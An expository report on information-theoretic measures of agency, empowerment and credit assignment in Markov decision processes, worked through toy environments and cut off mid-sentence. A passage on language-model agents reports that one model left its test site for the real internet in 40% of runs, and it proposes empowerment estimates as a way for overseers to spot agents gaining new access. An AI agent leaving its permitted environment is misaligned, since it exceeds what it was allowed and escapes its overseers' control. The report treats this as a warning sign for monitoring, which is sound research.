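# Measures of agency and irreversibility in Markov decision processes

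## Decision processes, information and four small environments

Measures of agency and irreversibility quantify how far an agent's actions determine what happens, and how far later actions can undo earlier ones. Suppose an agent makes three moves, a result follows, and we want to know which moves determined it. The first move alone may have done so, or the last alone, or the result may have depended on all three, so that changing any one of them would have changed it. Reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that studies how programs learn to act from rewards, has a practical version of this question called the credit assignment problem. Riddle (1999), in lecture notes on machine learning, describes it as the question of how much credit or blame each move in a sequence deserves for the final outcome.

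Measuring an agent's influence requires a model of how it acts in steps, which comes from decision theory, and a unit of influence, which comes from information theory.

### The decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). As Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, defines it, an MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ that sets the weight of later rewards. A run begins in a state S₀. The first action A₁ earns a reward R₁ and leads to S₁, the second action A₂ earns R₂ and leads to S₂, and so on. (Textbooks often number the actions from zero. Numbering from one has the advantage that A₁ is the first action.)

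"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a restriction on the state rather than on the process, since the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. An early move can therefore still matter later. If the first move determines what happens at the third step, the state must record that move.

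A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. The return is the total reward from some step onward, with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in an endless run and favours reaching a goal sooner. In a run with a known number of steps, the sum is finite without discounting, so γ = 1 is allowed.

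Two kinds of expected return do most of the work later on. The state value is the expected return from a state under a policy, and the action value also fixes the next action:

V^π(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ₋₁ = s], with all actions drawn from π

Q^π(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ₋₁ = s, Aₜ = a], with all actions after Aₜ drawn from π

The optimal values V∗(s) and Q∗(s, a) are the largest that any policy achieves. The optimal value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected optimal value of the next state: Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′), where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

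Rawat gives a two-state example small enough to check by hand. An engine is either good or worn. Keeping a good engine gives a reward of 1 and wears it out with probability ½. Keeping a worn one gives 0.2 and leaves it worn, while replacing an engine in either state gives −0.5 and yields a good one. With γ = 0.9, the best policy keeps good engines and replaces worn ones, and the optimal values are 5.34 for a good engine and 4.31 for a worn one. If the owner never replaces an engine, a worn one gives 0.2 forever, so its value is 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. This is less than half its optimal value, and the difference is due only to the owner's later behaviour, since the engine and the environment are the same.

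### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The unit of influence comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, who looked for a measure of uncertainty about which of several events will occur. His answer is the entropy,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which for a fair coin is exactly 1 bit. For a coin that always lands heads it is 0.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin X and writes down the result as Y, but gets it wrong one time in a hundred. How much does the note reveal about the coin? The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for a reader of the note, and the mutual information is the reduction:

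I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Shannon works through this case, in which 1% of the entries are wrong. After reading the note, the reader still has 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the coin, so the note carries 0.919 bits. This is less than 0.99, one bit minus the share of errors, because the reader does not know which entries are wrong. At an error rate of one half, half the entries still match the coin, but only by chance, so the mutual information is 0. Because mutual information measures dependence rather than agreement, it rises back to 1 bit if every entry is wrong, since the reader can reverse each one.

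Mutual information is also symmetric. Tishby and Polani's *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* lists its equivalent forms, among them H(Y) − H(Y | X), and none of them depends on which variable came first. A large value therefore cannot by itself show that an action caused an outcome. For example, if a commuter carries an umbrella whenever rain is forecast, that choice shares information with the weather but has no effect on it.

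Conditional mutual information deals with part of this problem by holding a third variable Z fixed:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

Given the forecast, the umbrella adds no information about the weather, so the conditional mutual information is 0. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. Suppose the note has an error rate of one half, and Z records whether each entry is wrong. Neither the entry nor Z alone gives any information about the toss, but a reader who has both can recover every toss, so I(X; Y | Z) is 1 bit although I(X; Y) is 0.

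Mutual information depends on the input as well as on the noise. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the note with 1% errors carries only about 0.41 bits, because there was less to learn in the first place. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the best case over all input distributions p(x), with the noise held fixed:

C = max I(X; Y)

For the 1% note, a fair coin is the best input, and the capacity is 0.919 bits. As Tishby and Polani point out, mutual information is concave in the input distribution, so a hill-climbing search for the maximum cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. The capacity from an agent's actions to its later states or observations is called empowerment.

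### Four environments

Four small environments show how each measure differs from the others. In each environment, the agent takes three actions, and each action is 0 or 1. The state consists of the step number and a small memory. The step number advances whatever the agent does, so the environments' transitions differ only in how an action changes the memory. The memory starts at 0 in the parity environment and blank in the others.

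| Environment | Effect of an action on the memory | Memory after the actions 1, 0, 1 | Possible final states |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice | The first action writes its value; later actions change nothing | 1, then 1, then 1 | 2 |
| Last-choice | Each action overwrites the memory with its value | 1, then 0, then 1 | 2 |
| Record | Each action adds its value to the end | 1, then 10, then 101 | 8 |
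| Parity | Action 1 flips the digit; action 0 leaves it alone | 1, then 1, then 0 | 2 |

In First-choice, the agent's first action selects one of two final states, and later actions have no effect on the outcome. In Last-choice, the final state depends only on the last action. In Record, the state permanently records every action. In Parity, the final state is the sum of the actions modulo 2, so it depends on whether the agent chose action 1 an odd or even number of times.

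All four environments satisfy the Markov property, but they need different amounts of memory to do so. First-choice must store the first action unchanged for two steps. Record must store every action, so after two actions it has four possible memories. Parity has only two at that point, because the sequences 0, 1 and 1, 0 lead to the same digit and nothing later depends on which of them occurred.

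The transitions are deterministic, so any uncertainty about the final state comes from the agent. Suppose the agent picks each action by a fair coin toss. In first-choice, last-choice and parity, four of the eight equally likely action sequences end in 0 and four end in 1, so an observer who saw only the final states could not tell these three environments apart, even over many runs. The environments differ in which actions the final state depends on, and a useful measure has to reflect that difference.

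The table does not specify a reward function, and any choice completes the MDP. The simplest gives a reward of 1 for ending in state 1 and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1.

### Three choices behind every measure

How much an action matters depends on what counts as the outcome. In the record environment, the outcome could be the whole final sequence or only its last digit. If it is only the last digit, record behaves exactly like last-choice. The outcome could also be the return. If the only reward is 1 for the sequence 111, the other seven of the eight final states have the same return, so the return doesn't distinguish between them. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, illustrate the general point with a man who decides whether to run his lawn sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to a model that contains only the sprinkler and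 the grass, though he can still walk around his garden.

Mutual information also depends on the distribution of the measured actions. If an agent always opens with 0, its first action has zero entropy and therefore zero mutual information with every other variable. In first-choice, that zero would accurately describe what varied between the runs, but it would be badly misleading as a description of what the first action could do. One can use the agent's actual action frequencies, impose equal probabilities, or maximize over all distributions as channel capacity does, and these can give three different numbers for the same environment.

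Finally, the continuation policy is what the agent does after the action under study. The first of three actions rarely produces the result alone, so a measure has to assume something about the other two. For example, with the reward of 1 for ending in state 1, we can compare the value of starting with action 0 to the value of starting with action 1.

| Continuation after the first action | Parity, first action 0 | Parity, first action 1 | First-choice, first action 0 | First-choice, first action 1 |
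|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play 0 twice | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Play at random | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Play optimally | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In parity, an agent that plays 0 at the last two steps does much worse if it also opens with 0. An agent that plays well does equally well after either opening, because it can make up for a 0 by playing a single 1 at the second or third step. Random play also makes the two openings equal, because the later coin tosses randomize the digit and the agent gets ½ on average either way. In first-choice, later play can't change the result, so all three rows agree.

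Sutton and Barto give a starker example from golf, where each stroke has a reward of −1 and the value of a position is minus the number of strokes still needed. Under the policy of always using the putter, a ball in a sand trap has value −∞ because putting never gets it out. This value depends on the policy, and a player free to change clubs could still get the ball out. Riddle notes that a player can also lose a game after optimal early moves if poor ones follow.

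Random continuation assumes a particular kind of incompetence, so it is no more neutral than optimal continuation, which assumes a skill that the agent may lack. In a grid example from Sutton and Barto, with γ = 0.9, every exit from one square gives a reward of 10, but the square's value under random moves is only 8.8. This is because the exit leads to a place where a random walker is likely to bump into the edge and receive a penalty, whereas a competent agent would avoid the edge.

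*SynAct* (2026), a paper on training large language model agents, scores a decision point by the mutual information between the action taken there and the outcome reached afterwards, estimated from a few sampled runs. The estimate is the entropy of the outcomes over all the runs minus the average entropy that remains after grouping the runs by action. This method fixes all three choices: the outcome is the label a run receives at the end, the action distribution is the observed share of runs for each action, and the continuation policy is whatever the agent did afterwards. If the agent later learns to recover from a wrong step, the score of that step can fall even though the environment has not changed.

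Small samples can also make the formula overstate influence. If each of two actions is tried once and fair coin tosses decide the outcomes, the outcomes will differ half the time, and the formula will then give one bit of influence when there is none. *SynAct* counts an action only if it appears in a minimum number of runs, and scores a decision point only if at least two actions qualify. These rules reduce the error but don't eliminate it.

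### Influence, irreversibility and agency

Influence is the extent to which an agent's action changes what happens next in a given situation. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius measure it with conditional mutual information. An action is irreversible if no policy can afterwards return to the earlier state with certainty. MacDermott and colleagues use "agency" to mean goal-directedness, or acting as if trying to steer the world in some direction. Influence is one of the eight dimensions of agency they discuss.

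The three are distinct even in the smallest environment. An agent in first-choice might pick its first action by tossing a coin. That action fixes the final state and nothing later can undo it, but the agent is not aiming at anything. Evidence of a goal would have to come from how its behaviour changes when the consequences change. The man with the sprinkler waters his lawn because watering makes the grass green, and if the grass stopped needing water, he would probably leave the sprinkler off.

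## Empowerment: how much an agent could influence what comes next

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent's situation allows it to have on its surroundings, regardless of its habits or goals. A robot that never moves has no effect on a room full of levers, but it can still have high empowerment because it could pull them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed the measure as a general motive for animals and robots that have no specific task. They drew on the board game Othello, where a player with more available moves is better off on average. Counting moves is too crude for a general measure, because several moves can have the same result and one move can have different results. Empowerment instead measures, in bits, how many results the agent can reliably tell apart and bring about.

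### The definition

For an agent that starts in state s and takes n actions, the n-step empowerment is

Empₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | S₀ = s),

where the maximum runs over all distributions p(a₁, …, aₙ) of action sequences. The definition treats the n actions as one message and the state after the last action as the message received. The distribution covers whole sequences, so the actions can depend on each other. For example, it could put half its weight on 000 and half on 111.

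Taking the maximum removes the agent's own policy from the calculation. The later paper *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares this to taking out the agent's controller and studying the empty shell that remains. A purely random source, independent of everything else, then picks the actions, so any information the later state carries about the actions must have come from the actions themselves. This solves the problem of the commuter with the umbrella. If a coin toss decides whether the commuter carries an umbrella, the umbrella carries no information about the rain, so the commuter's empowerment over the weather is 0.

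Strictly speaking, the output is what the agent's sensors register after n steps, not the full state. An effect the agent can never perceive therefore adds nothing to its empowerment. In the four environments, the agent sees the whole state, so the output is the full state. Klyubin and colleagues also allow other outputs, such as the whole series of sensor readings over the n steps.

### Counting reachable end states

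If every action sequence leads to exactly one end state, the calculation becomes a count. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, start from the form

I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ) = H(Sₙ) − H(Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ).

The actions determine the end state, so the second term is 0 and only H(Sₙ) remains to maximize. Entropy is largest when the possible values are equally likely. The agent can always make the end states equally likely by choosing one action sequence for each reachable end state and giving these sequences equal probability. With N reachable end states, empowerment is therefore log₂ N.

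The table gives the results for the four environments over three steps. In the last column, the outcome is all three states S₁, S₂ and S₃ together.

| Environment | Reachable end states | Empowerment over the end state | Empowerment over all three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Last-choice | 2 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Record | 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Parity | 2 | 1 bit | 3 bits |

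Last-choice and parity gain 2 bits in the last column because each of the eight action sequences produces a different series of memory values, even though the final memory holds only one digit. First-choice gains nothing because its memory never changes after the first step.

The same counting works in larger worlds. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, considers an agent that can step in four directions or stay put on an open grid. The agent can reach 61 cells in five moves, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. Near a box that the agent can push and see, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can end in the same cell with the box in different places. If the agent cannot sense the box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, because the box still moves when pushed but the agent cannot detect the change.

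### Why not assume uniform actions?

A simpler measure would skip the maximization and give every action sequence the same probability. Its value can differ greatly from empowerment in general, but the two are equal in the four environments because equal probabilities over the eight sequences also make the end states equally likely.

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, imagine an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and one leads to state 2. If the agent chooses uniformly, state 2 occurs 1% of the time, so the mutual information is the entropy of a 1% event, about 0.08 bits. This suggests that the agent has almost no influence, although it can choose freely between two outcomes. Capacity is the maximum mutual information over all action distributions. Here it is 1 bit, reached by putting half the probability on the action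 that leads to state 2 and spreading the other half over the rest. Adding a thousand more actions that lead to state 1 would not change the capacity.

The record environment shows the same effect if the outcome is the return and only the sequence 111 earns a reward. When the agent chooses actions uniformly at random, it earns the reward one time in eight, and the mutual information is 0.54 bits. The capacity is 1 bit, because the agent can choose whether to earn the reward.

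Longer horizons make the problem worse. Jung and colleagues use an environment with three states, one of them absorbing, meaning that the agent can never leave it. They report an effective number of choices, which is 2 raised to the number of bits. In state 2, the agent has two actions with different results, so it has two choices. Over five steps it has 32 action sequences, most of which end in the absorbing state. Under uniform actions, the effective number of choices falls from 2 to 1.14, while the capacity stays at 2. In the absorbing state, both measures give 1 choice, or 0 bits, at every horizon.

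However, capacity, being the maximum, describes an agent that knows which of the hundred buttons is different, while the uniform figure describes what an agent would achieve by pressing buttons at random. An agent that doesn't know its environment may have much less influence in practice than its empowerment implies.

### Computing the capacity

When actions have random results, empowerment can't be found by simply counting reachable states, and the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions and repeatedly shifts probability toward those whose results are easiest to distinguish from the results of the others.

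Each round begins with the overall distribution of results, q(s) = Σ p(a) P(s | a), where the sum runs over the actions. (For longer horizons, each a stands for a whole sequence.) The algorithm then scores each action by how far its results differ from this average:

d(a) = Σ P(s | a) log₂ [P(s | a) / q(s)]

The sum runs over the results s. The average of d(a), weighted by p(a), is the current mutual information. Finally, the algorithm multiplies each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a) and rescales the probabilities so they add to 1. It stops when the mutual information no longer rises noticeably.

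Suppose an agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing it turns on a lamp half the time. Otherwise, the lamp stays off.

| Round | Probability of pressing | d(leave alone) | d(press) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

Leaving the button alone has the higher score at first because its result is certain, so the algorithm lowers the probability of pressing. As leaving it alone becomes more common, its result becomes less distinctive, until the two scores are equal at 0.322 bits. The agent has two actions but only about a third of a bit of influence, because the lamp can be dark after either one.

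With deterministic results, one round is enough. In the example with 100 actions, the hundredth starts with probability 0.01 and its result has q = 0.01, so the update multiplies the action's probability by 100. The other 99 probabilities barely change, so after rescaling, the hundredth action has probability ½.

Empowerment is hard to compute in practice because there are so many possible action sequences. Five actions over ten steps give almost ten million, and Jung and colleagues note that, in their version for continuous states, the computation in each round grows with the square of that number. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, replaced the sampling with formulas for bell-shaped distributions and tested the method on a simulated pendulum. Empowerment was highest where the pendulum stood upright and still.

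### Fixed plans and feedback

All the values so far are for open-loop empowerment, which assumes that the agent chooses its whole action sequence in advance. Closed-loop empowerment lets later actions depend on what the agent observes along the way.

In an environment with randomness, open-loop empowerment can be zero even when closed-loop empowerment is as high as possible. Suppose the environment first shows a fair random bit W. The agent then chooses an action A, either 0 or 1, and the end state is A XOR W, which is 0 if the action matches W and 1 if it doesn't. If the agent commits to an action before seeing W, the end state is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever action it chose, so the open-loop empowerment is 0 bits. An agent that sees W first can match it to end in 0 or play the opposite to end in 1, so its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

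The mutual information between the action and the end state does not capture this control. If the agent that looks first aims for 0 and 1 equally often, its action carries 0 bits about the end state, because W is random. As in the example of the note that was wrong half the time, holding the third variable fixed, here W, recovers the missing bit: I(A; S | W) = 1.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines closed-loop empowerment using directed information, a version of mutual information for sequences that counts only influence running forward in time. Directed information sums, over all steps, the information that the actions so far carry about the next state, given the states already seen. In the XOR example, this adds 0 bits when W appears and 1 bit at the end. Closed-loop empowerment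 is the maximum directed information over all policies that can react to the past. These policies include fixed plans, so the closed-loop value is never below the open-loop value.

Most of the literature uses the open-loop version because it is simpler to compute. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. In deterministic environments it makes no difference, since an agent that knows the rules can predict every observation. But when an agent has k random bits to match with k actions, the open-loop and closed-loop values differ by k bits. Their expectation therefore fails wherever the agent observes something useful along the way.

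A researcher can also recover some of the difference by computing the open-loop value after W has appeared. Even a fixed action then controls the end state, and the remaining empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues write that knowing the current state never lowers average empowerment. If an agent knows only part of the state, its average empowerment falls between the values for full knowledge and no knowledge.

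### A maze with a cue

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, apply this idea to a T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock, and the two arrangements are equally likely. The agent can go left, go right, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. The arms are traps, so once the agent has entered one, every later action gives the same observation.

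Wilson and colleagues compute one-step empowerment from the agent's beliefs about what it will observe, which they set equal to the true probabilities.

At the start, going left or right gives cheese or a shock with equal probability, so the agent can't tell the two actions apart by their outcomes. Visiting the cue shows a sign pointing left or right, which neither arm can produce. The agent therefore has two distinguishable choices, visiting an arm or visiting the cue, and an empowerment of log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

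If the agent enters an arm first, all three actions then lead to the same observation, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits whether it found the cheese or the shock.

If the agent visits the cue first and the sign points right, then going right gives cheese, going left gives a shock, and staying at the cue shows the sign again. These are three different results, so empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

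The maze is the same, but the cue has changed what the agent knows, just as seeing W did in the XOR example. A two-step plan fixed at the start would still give the agent only 1 bit, because an agent that can't react to the cue gains nothing from visiting it.

Wilson and colleagues treat the three values as intermediate, low and high agency. But the same agent with the same preferences has all three values, so they are better read as descriptions of its position and knowledge. The values also don't depend on what the agent wants. After the cue, an agent that only maximized empowerment would stay there forever, because reaching the cheese would reduce its empowerment from 1.58 bits to zero.

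Empowerment also depends heavily on the choice of observations. A standard software version of the maze reports the agent's position, the reward and the context together, which makes 24 possible observations. Because the agent can see where it is, each action leads to different observations, and empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. Wilson and colleagues therefore built a smaller maze and suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about. If we count only cheese, shock or neither, empowerment at the start is again 1 bit.

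### Estimating empowerment in language-model agents

Agents built on large language models act through text, so there is no short list of their states or possible actions. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces EELMA, a method that estimates an agent's influence from records of its behaviour. EELMA estimates what the paper calls effective empowerment, the average mutual information between an action and a later state, given the current state. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely.

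Effective empowerment uses the agent's own policy, so it is not a capacity. It measures the influence an agent exercises rather than how much it could have. An agent with one fixed response to a state therefore scores 0 there, like the agent that always opens with 0. Song and colleagues collected runs under many goals, which makes the actions vary, so their estimates depend on the mix of goals as well as on the agent.

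EELMA trains two scoring networks. The first takes an observation and learns to pick out a true later observation from among ones taken from other runs. The second learns the same task but also takes the action as input. If the action makes the later observation easier to identify, the second network's scores rise, and the average difference between the two networks' scores is the estimate of effective empowerment. Both networks work on numerical summaries of the text, so differently worded descriptions of the same state can count as the same state.

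Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of two small games, where they could calculate the true values. In one, the agent moves around a grid with boxes. The other is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When they reworded the observations at random, direct counting was off by about 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 in the Tower of Hanoi, while EELMA was off by about 0.05 and 0.13.

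Effective empowerment also fell when the agent was not told to reason step by step before acting, from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Average reward fell too. In harder versions of the games, with more boxes or disks, effective empowerment dropped further below the capacity, which Song and colleagues computed with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The gap between the two measures how much of the available influence an agent fails to use.

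Song and colleagues then tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents browse working copies of websites. Effective empowerment rose with average reward in three of the four domains, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. It was unrelated to reward in the fourth, a shopping site, where they suggest the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices rather than moving around the site. With all domains combined, the correlation was only 0.39, but measures of variety in the agents' behaviour had even lower correlations, at 0.16 or less.

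On the Reddit tasks, the model Qwen2.5 left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs. Its actions led to many different pages, so its effective empowerment was high even though it was failing the tasks. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, three sizes of Qwen2.5 scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 for effective empowerment, in the same order as their rewards. This is weak evidence that the measure tracks reward, because three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. On the retail tasks the order reversed, because the smaller models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages. All three models passed only 3% to 7% of the retail tasks.

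In a last experiment, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so that agents had to find and enter a username and password. GPT-4o, given a memory of one step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details had an average effective empowerment of 0.27 bits, against −0.09 for invalid ones. True effective empowerment can't be negative, so the −0.09 is an estimation error, but the gap between the two averages is several times larger than that error. Most of the effect came from the password. The difference between valid and invalid usernames alone was not statistically significant, which makes sense, since a valid username doesn't give access without the password.

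No one had specified in advance that logging in was important, so an overseer could use such estimates to look for moments when an agent gains access to something new, without having to list those moments beforehand. The runaway visits to the real internet would also have stood out, but there the high estimate was a warning sign rather than evidence of skill.

### Rewards, horizons and totals

Empowerment does not depend on the reward function, which is both its main attraction and the source of the most serious objection to it. A panel with one switch that controls the heating gives its user 1 bit of empowerment, while a panel with broken heating and ten decorative lights gives 10 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment can prefer an interface that offers endless influence over things irrelevant to every goal the person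 might have, even when another interface would let the person achieve all of those goals. They compare empowerment with a measure based on attaining goals, a type of measure covered in the later discussion of agency.

Defenders reply that options are often useful whatever the goal turns out to be. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares, using no information about rewards. The values were higher around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, around the destination, because picking up or dropping off a passenger has an effect there. The taxi also has to go to those places to do its job. But Salge and colleagues concede that an agent that maximizes empowerment will not seek out a goal state with few options. Finishing a task often means giving options up, as with the cheese in the maze.

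One remedy is to restrict which outcomes count, as Wilson and colleagues propose. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) also does this, by including a matrix in the definition that selects the parts of the future state an agent seeks to control. With the right selection, the ten decorative lights no longer count. But making this selection requires at least a rough idea of what matters, so a restricted measure loses some of the independence from goals that made empowerment attractive. It also does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, so a switch that can only turn the heating off or set the house on fire still gives its user 1 bit.

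The choice of horizon can also change the answer. As Klyubin and colleagues point out in *Keep Your Options Open*, empowerment measures only what the agent can reach within n steps. Suppose an agent can enter a hall with four doors or a corridor with two, and each door leads to a separate room. The agent can stay in the corridor's rooms, but the floors of the hall's rooms all drop it into the same pit one step later. With a horizon of one step, the hall has an empowerment of 2 bits and the corridor 1 bit, so an agent that maximizes empowerment enters the hall. With a horizon of two steps, the hall has 0 bits. One-way doors like these need a separate measure, which this report covers later.

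A longer horizon reveals the pit, but it takes more computation and can hide differences between safe positions. Klyubin and colleagues, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, map a maze of 100 cells in which the ten-step empowerment ranges from 4.50 to 6.41 bits. Dead ends score low and central cells score high. If the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach every cell from anywhere, all the cells have the same score, log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Averaging over several horizons avoids relying on a single one, and the random number of steps in effective empowerment has a similar purpose, but the weights on near and distant steps are then a further assumption.

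Even with a suitable outcome and horizon, empowerment is a total for the whole action sequence. First-choice, last-choice and parity each have 1 bit of empowerment over the end state, although that bit depends on the first action in first-choice, the last action in last-choice, and all three actions in parity. Recomputing empowerment after each action, as in the T-maze, separates first-choice from the other two, because it drops to 0 bits after the first action. Recomputing doesn't separate last-choice from parity, since both stay at 1 bit until the final action. Telling those two apart requires a way to split the total between the individual steps.

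## Dividing influence between early and late actions

If an agent picks its three actions by independent fair coin tosses, the actions together carry 1 bit of information about the final state in first-choice, last-choice and parity, and 3 bits in record. To see where in the run that information comes from, we can give each action a credit in bits. The three natural ways to do this agree when each action has its own separate effect, but disagree when actions combine, as in parity.

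### Three credits for one action

Let Y be the outcome, which for now is the final state. The credit of action Aₜ can be the information it carries about Y

- alone: I(Aₜ; Y)
- in order: I(Aₜ; Y | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)
- given all the others: I(Aₜ; Y | every action except Aₜ)

The formulas differ only in what we already know when we learn Aₜ: nothing, the earlier actions, or all the other actions.

Parity shows why this matters. If we learn only the first action, the final digit is as uncertain as before, because the other two actions are still coin tosses. The first action's credit alone is therefore 0, and the same is true of the second and third. If we learn the actions in order, the first two don't reduce our uncertainty about the digit, but the third determines it, so the credits are 0, 0 and 1. If we already know any two actions, the remaining one always determines the digit, so each action's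 credit given all the others is 1.

| Environment | Alone | In order | Given all the others | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 bit |
| Last-choice | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 bit |
| Record | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 bits |
| Parity | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 bit |

Only the in-order credits always add up to the total. The proof is the chain rule for mutual information. The total is H(Y) − H(Y | A₁, A₂, A₃), and we can split that difference into steps:

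I(A₁, A₂, A₃; Y) = [H(Y) − H(Y | A₁)] + [H(Y | A₁) − H(Y | A₁, A₂)] + [H(Y | A₁, A₂) − H(Y | A₁, A₂, A₃)]

The middle terms cancel, so the two sides are equal, and each bracket is the in-order credit of one action. The argument works for any number of actions and any distribution over them. The other two versions of credit don't always add up to the total. Parity is a counterexample for both, because its total is 1 bit, but the credits add up to 0 bits when each action is measured alone and 3 bits when each is measured given all the others.

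When the actions are independent, these errors have a known direction. Let Z be some of the other actions. Because Aₜ is independent of Z, I(Aₜ; Y | Z) equals I(Aₜ; Y, Z), the information Aₜ shares with Y and Z together, which is at least as much as it shares with Y alone. Conditioning on more of the other actions therefore never lowers an action's credit. As a result, the credits measured for each action alone never add up to more than the total, and the credits conditioned on all the other actions never add up to less. Both bounds can fail when the actions are correlated.

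The chain rule also works in any other order. If we learn parity's actions from last to first, the first action gets the whole bit. Averaging over all six orders, a method game theory calls the Shapley value, gives each action a third of a bit. Time order is a sensible choice because the actions happen in that order, but the other divisions also add up to the correct total.

The four environments only produce whole bits. For a fractional case, suppose the final state is the majority of the three actions. One vote for 1 raises the probability of ending in 1 from ½ to ¾, so each action alone gets 0.19 bits of credit. In order, the actions get 0.19, 0.31 and 0.50 bits. The third gets half a bit because its vote matters only when the first two disagree, which happens half the time. Given the other two, each action gets 0.50 bits for the same reason. The in-order credits rise from first to last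 even though majority rule treats the three votes identically.

### What each credit answers, and a score for early against late

The credit an action gets alone measures what an observer learns about the result from seeing only that action. This is the right measure for someone who has a single log entry and wants to predict the result. It would be a poor guide to responsibility in the parity example, where each action gets zero credit even though the actions together fully determine the digit.

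The in-order credit measures how much each action reduces the remaining uncertainty of an observer who watches the run live. It shows which action settles the outcome. In parity, the observer's forecast stays at 50:50 until the third action makes the outcome certain, so that action gets all the credit.

An action's credit given all the other actions shows whether it could have changed the result. When the environment is deterministic and each action is a fair coin toss, this credit equals the probability that changing that action alone would have changed Y. The probability is 1 for every action in the parity example and 1/2 for each voter in the majority example.

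The versions also assume different continuation policies. The credits alone and in order average over what the agent does later, so here they assume random continuation. The credit given all the others keeps the later actions as they were, so it assumes a fixed plan. In parity, the choice of 0 or 1 as the opening action therefore made no difference under random play but determined the outcome when the agent then played 0 twice. None of the three versions assumes that the agent later plays well, as the reward-based measures in a later section do.

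The first action's credit minus the last action's gives a single score for the balance between early and late influence. With binary actions, it runs from −1 to 1. First-choice scores 1 on all three versions, last-choice scores −1, and record scores 0. Parity scores 0 when each action is credited alone, −1 when actions are credited in order, and 0 when each is credited given all the others, so it counts as late-decided only on the in-order version.

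The score discards the individual credits and their total, so it is best read alongside them. Parity's two zeros come from 0 − 0 and 1 − 1, which are opposite situations. Record also scores 0, although it has three times as much information to divide, as does an environment in which only the second action matters. In a noisy environment, the score also depends on the length of the run, because the influence of early actions can decay over time.

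### Directed information

So far the outcome has come after all the actions. But an agent usually observes something after every action and can react to it, and then mutual information includes the influence of observations on actions as well as the influence of actions on observations. Suppose an agent makes a move before each of three fair coin tosses. Its first move is always 0, and each later move repeats the previous toss. The mutual information between the moves and the tosses is 2 bits, because the second and third moves match the first two tosses, even though the agent has no effect on the coin.

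Directed information, the quantity behind closed-loop empowerment, removes this error. James Massey introduced it in 1990, building on earlier work by Hans Marko on two-way communication. For actions A and observations O, where each action Aᵢ comes just before the observation Oᵢ, it is

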